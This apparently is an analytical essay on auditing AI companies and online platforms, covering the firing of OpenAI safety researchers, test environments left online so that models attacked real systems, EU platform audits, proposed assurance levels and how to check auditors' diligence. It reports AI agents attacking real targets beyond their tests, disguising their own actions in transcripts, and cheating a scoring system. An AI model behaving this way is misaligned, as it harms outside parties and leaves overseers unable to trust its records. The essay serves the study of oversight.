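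KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Mikita Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Another researcher, Jasmine Wang, warned that remaining staff would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

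OpenAI replied that all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found problems beyond those the researchers discussed in their public letter. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI declined to discuss the details publicly, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

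The dispute could affect audits whoever is right. In a post that CNBC quoted, Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak. If employees are unsure what they may tell an auditor, a diligent auditor has to spend longer getting answers, while a careless one can still rely on the company's summary. Auditors would then save more effort by being careless.

Written permission would remove some of that uncertainty. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR that allows its employees to share confidential information during an investigation of several incidents in its own tests. The agreement covers records from outside the period of the incidents and initially runs for eight weeks, compared with the two days first planned at OpenAI.

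### Tests that reached real systems

METR is investigating incidents in tests run with Irregular, a company of about 35 employees that builds environments where AI companies can test their models' hacking skills. Some of these environments were connected to the internet when they should not have been, and models instructed to attack imaginary targets attacked real systems instead. Four AI companies disclosed such cases in 2026.

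| Company | What it said |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A misunderstanding with Irregular left the test environment online. It disclosed three incidents in July and later a fourth. |
| OpenAI | Irregular had misconfigured the environment. A fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, which the model then attacked. |
| Meta | It learned of a similar case from Irregular and was investigating. |
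| Google | It was the last of the four to disclose, about seven weeks after Anthropic. |
| Irregular | All the cases came from the same problem, and no issues remained open. |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts come from Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) and Willison (2026), who quotes OpenAI's statement. Meta's account comes from StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, which relays CNBC's reporting in Romanian.

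Irregular was slow to reveal how far the problem had spread. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early August the company declined to say whether any other clients were affected. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it had already told Google in late July. Irregular may have owed its clients confidentiality, but people whose systems a model had attacked could not rely on it for a full account.

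Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that internet access was available by mistake. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that security experts found important questions unanswered, and that the company still did not say how many incidents there were in total.

One of Anthropic's cases dated from January, but nobody found it until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. This delay is more worrying than the open connection itself, which even a careful evaluator could have left by mistake. Close monitoring of outgoing traffic might have revealed it much sooner.

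Anthropic had the records and could also have reviewed them earlier, but it began only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The public accounts do not describe what Irregular's staff checked before each test, so it is unclear how much they were to blame. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no commercial clients, also reported models attacking real systems during its tests.

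OpenAI and Anthropic said they would continue to work with Irregular. They may have judged the error an honest mistake or had few other firms to turn to. Either way, Irregular kept two of its most important clients after an error that harmed outsiders, which suggests that the fear of losing business does little to protect them. A licensing authority could at least require someone other than the evaluator to confirm that the test environment is sealed before each test. That is much easier to check than how hard an evaluator looked for dangers.

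### Compulsory audits of online platforms

Companies invited the evaluators in all these cases. The European Union's Digital Services Act instead requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The audits cover how platforms manage risks such as illegal content and harm to children, including risks from generative AI, but they don't test AI models themselves. The platforms published the first audits in late 2024.

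Some auditors have reached unfavorable conclusions about their clients. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub as non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that verification would drive people to less safe alternatives, and FTI rejected that reasoning. FTI also found that AliExpress had not shown its measures against illegal and unsafe products to be effective enough, although AliExpress rated its own risk of fraud as very low.

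These findings are evidence against the idea that an auditor chosen and paid by the client always gives a clean report. FTI still had Pornhub's business after the first adverse finding. But the findings are little evidence of effort, because anyone could see that Pornhub had no site-wide age check, and AliExpress had already been fined €550m over such products. A finding that took weeks of investigation would be better evidence of diligence.

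Other auditors left out some of the subjects that mattered most. KPMG did not assess TikTok's protection of minors, its transparency or its tools for reporting illegal content, because regulators were investigating those subjects. Deloitte left out seven potential risks at the online shop Shein for the same reason. Both firms said the regulators had information that the auditors could not obtain. That is a fair reason not to give a verdict, but it is less clear why it would stop an auditor from testing whether a reporting tool works. An auditor who leaves a subject out also saves the cost of examining it.

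Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only to meet a legal requirement. The published audits do not show whether this has happened, and nobody appears to have repeated them to check.

### Stating how much the auditor took on trust

People who read audit reports could judge AI audits more easily if auditors described them on a common scale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a scale, with four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system within a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. Fortune (2026) compares this level to the outside evaluations that AI companies already use.

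At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies, but say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

The levels would show report users what an auditor had been able to see, which clean reports do not currently show, but not how hard the auditor had looked. An auditor with AAL-2 access could still stop after three days, and would save more by doing so than an auditor at a lower level, because a proper AAL-2 audit takes more work. If *q* stays the same, a higher level therefore requires a larger bond or a more valuable licence.

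Many of the paper's authors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, which may gain clients if such audits become standard. However, the authors also call for rules that would restrict evaluators, such as requirements to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and AI companies.

### Whether a second team could repeat the audit

The back-checks in Gujarat worked because a second team could measure the same chimney. A second team could also reread an AI auditor's records or rerun its tests, if the company had kept what the team needed. At OpenAI, the model that did most of the damage still exists in encrypted form, but the company said that even its own researchers could not use it. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data, according to The Decoder.

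AI agents may have altered the records of their own actions, which is an unusual weakness in this kind of evidence. METR estimated that agents had disguised some of their actions in over 7 per cent of the transcripts it read. All the cases it found were small and easy to spot. To see how much was missing from their records, its investigators also traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the records covered well over 95 per cent of the relevant message activity. Repeating that check would take a second team much less time than repeating the whole investigation.

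Rerunning tests is harder because a model does not behave the same way every time. If it does something dangerous in one run in 100, an auditor who runs 50 tests has a 61 per cent chance of missing it, while one who runs 300 has a 5 per cent chance. A second team's finding the danger therefore does not prove that the first was careless, though logs can at least confirm how many tests the first auditor ran.

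Two honest auditors can report different results from the same records. In the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible to complete as intended, by its designers' estimate. If 35 tasks in 100 are impossible and a model completes 52, it scores 52 per cent on the whole test and 80 per cent on the tasks it could have completed. The agents had also found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, and OpenAI's scoring would have accepted those answers. An auditor who only counted answers would have reported great skill, even though the records showed cheating. To grade auditors fairly, an authority would have to decide how to score such cases before the tests begin.

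The product may also have changed by the time the second team arrives. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and suggest that audit findings should expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Axios that public release is no longer the important barrier to harm. If he is right, evaluators also need to test models during training, and companies would have to keep many more versions for anyone to repeat the tests.

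Random samples are of little use for finding rare events. Anthropic found its first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. A second team that checked 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 2 per cent chance of finding any of the three. Anthropic found the fourth in a later search of about 481 million transcripts. Software can search everything, but somebody has to pay for the computing.

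### Planting records for the auditor to find

Long records do let an authority hide many planted faults in a single audit. Suppose it slips ten invented records of misconduct into one audit in five, and an auditor fails if it reports fewer than six of them. A diligent auditor has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, while a careless auditor, which looks at only a fifth of the records, has a 20 per cent chance. If the misses are independent, the careless auditor fails 99 per cent of these tests and the diligent one fails 0.2 per cent. A bond of about $3.9m would then deter carelessness, compared with about $143m in the earlier example, where one audit in five was repeated and there was one natural fault in every 20 products.

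An auditor's misses might not be independent, though, if the same software reads every record. METR's search for altered transcripts missed several cases that its investigators found by other means, partly because the disguises were too complex for the software to follow. A diligent auditor whose software had a similar weakness could miss all ten planted records and lose its bond.

The audited firm would also have to help insert the planted records without warning the auditor. A firm that wanted its real faults overlooked might tell the auditor which records were planted. The method measures only how carefully an auditor reads the records it receives, so an auditor could find all ten planted records and still never ask for the ones the firm left out.
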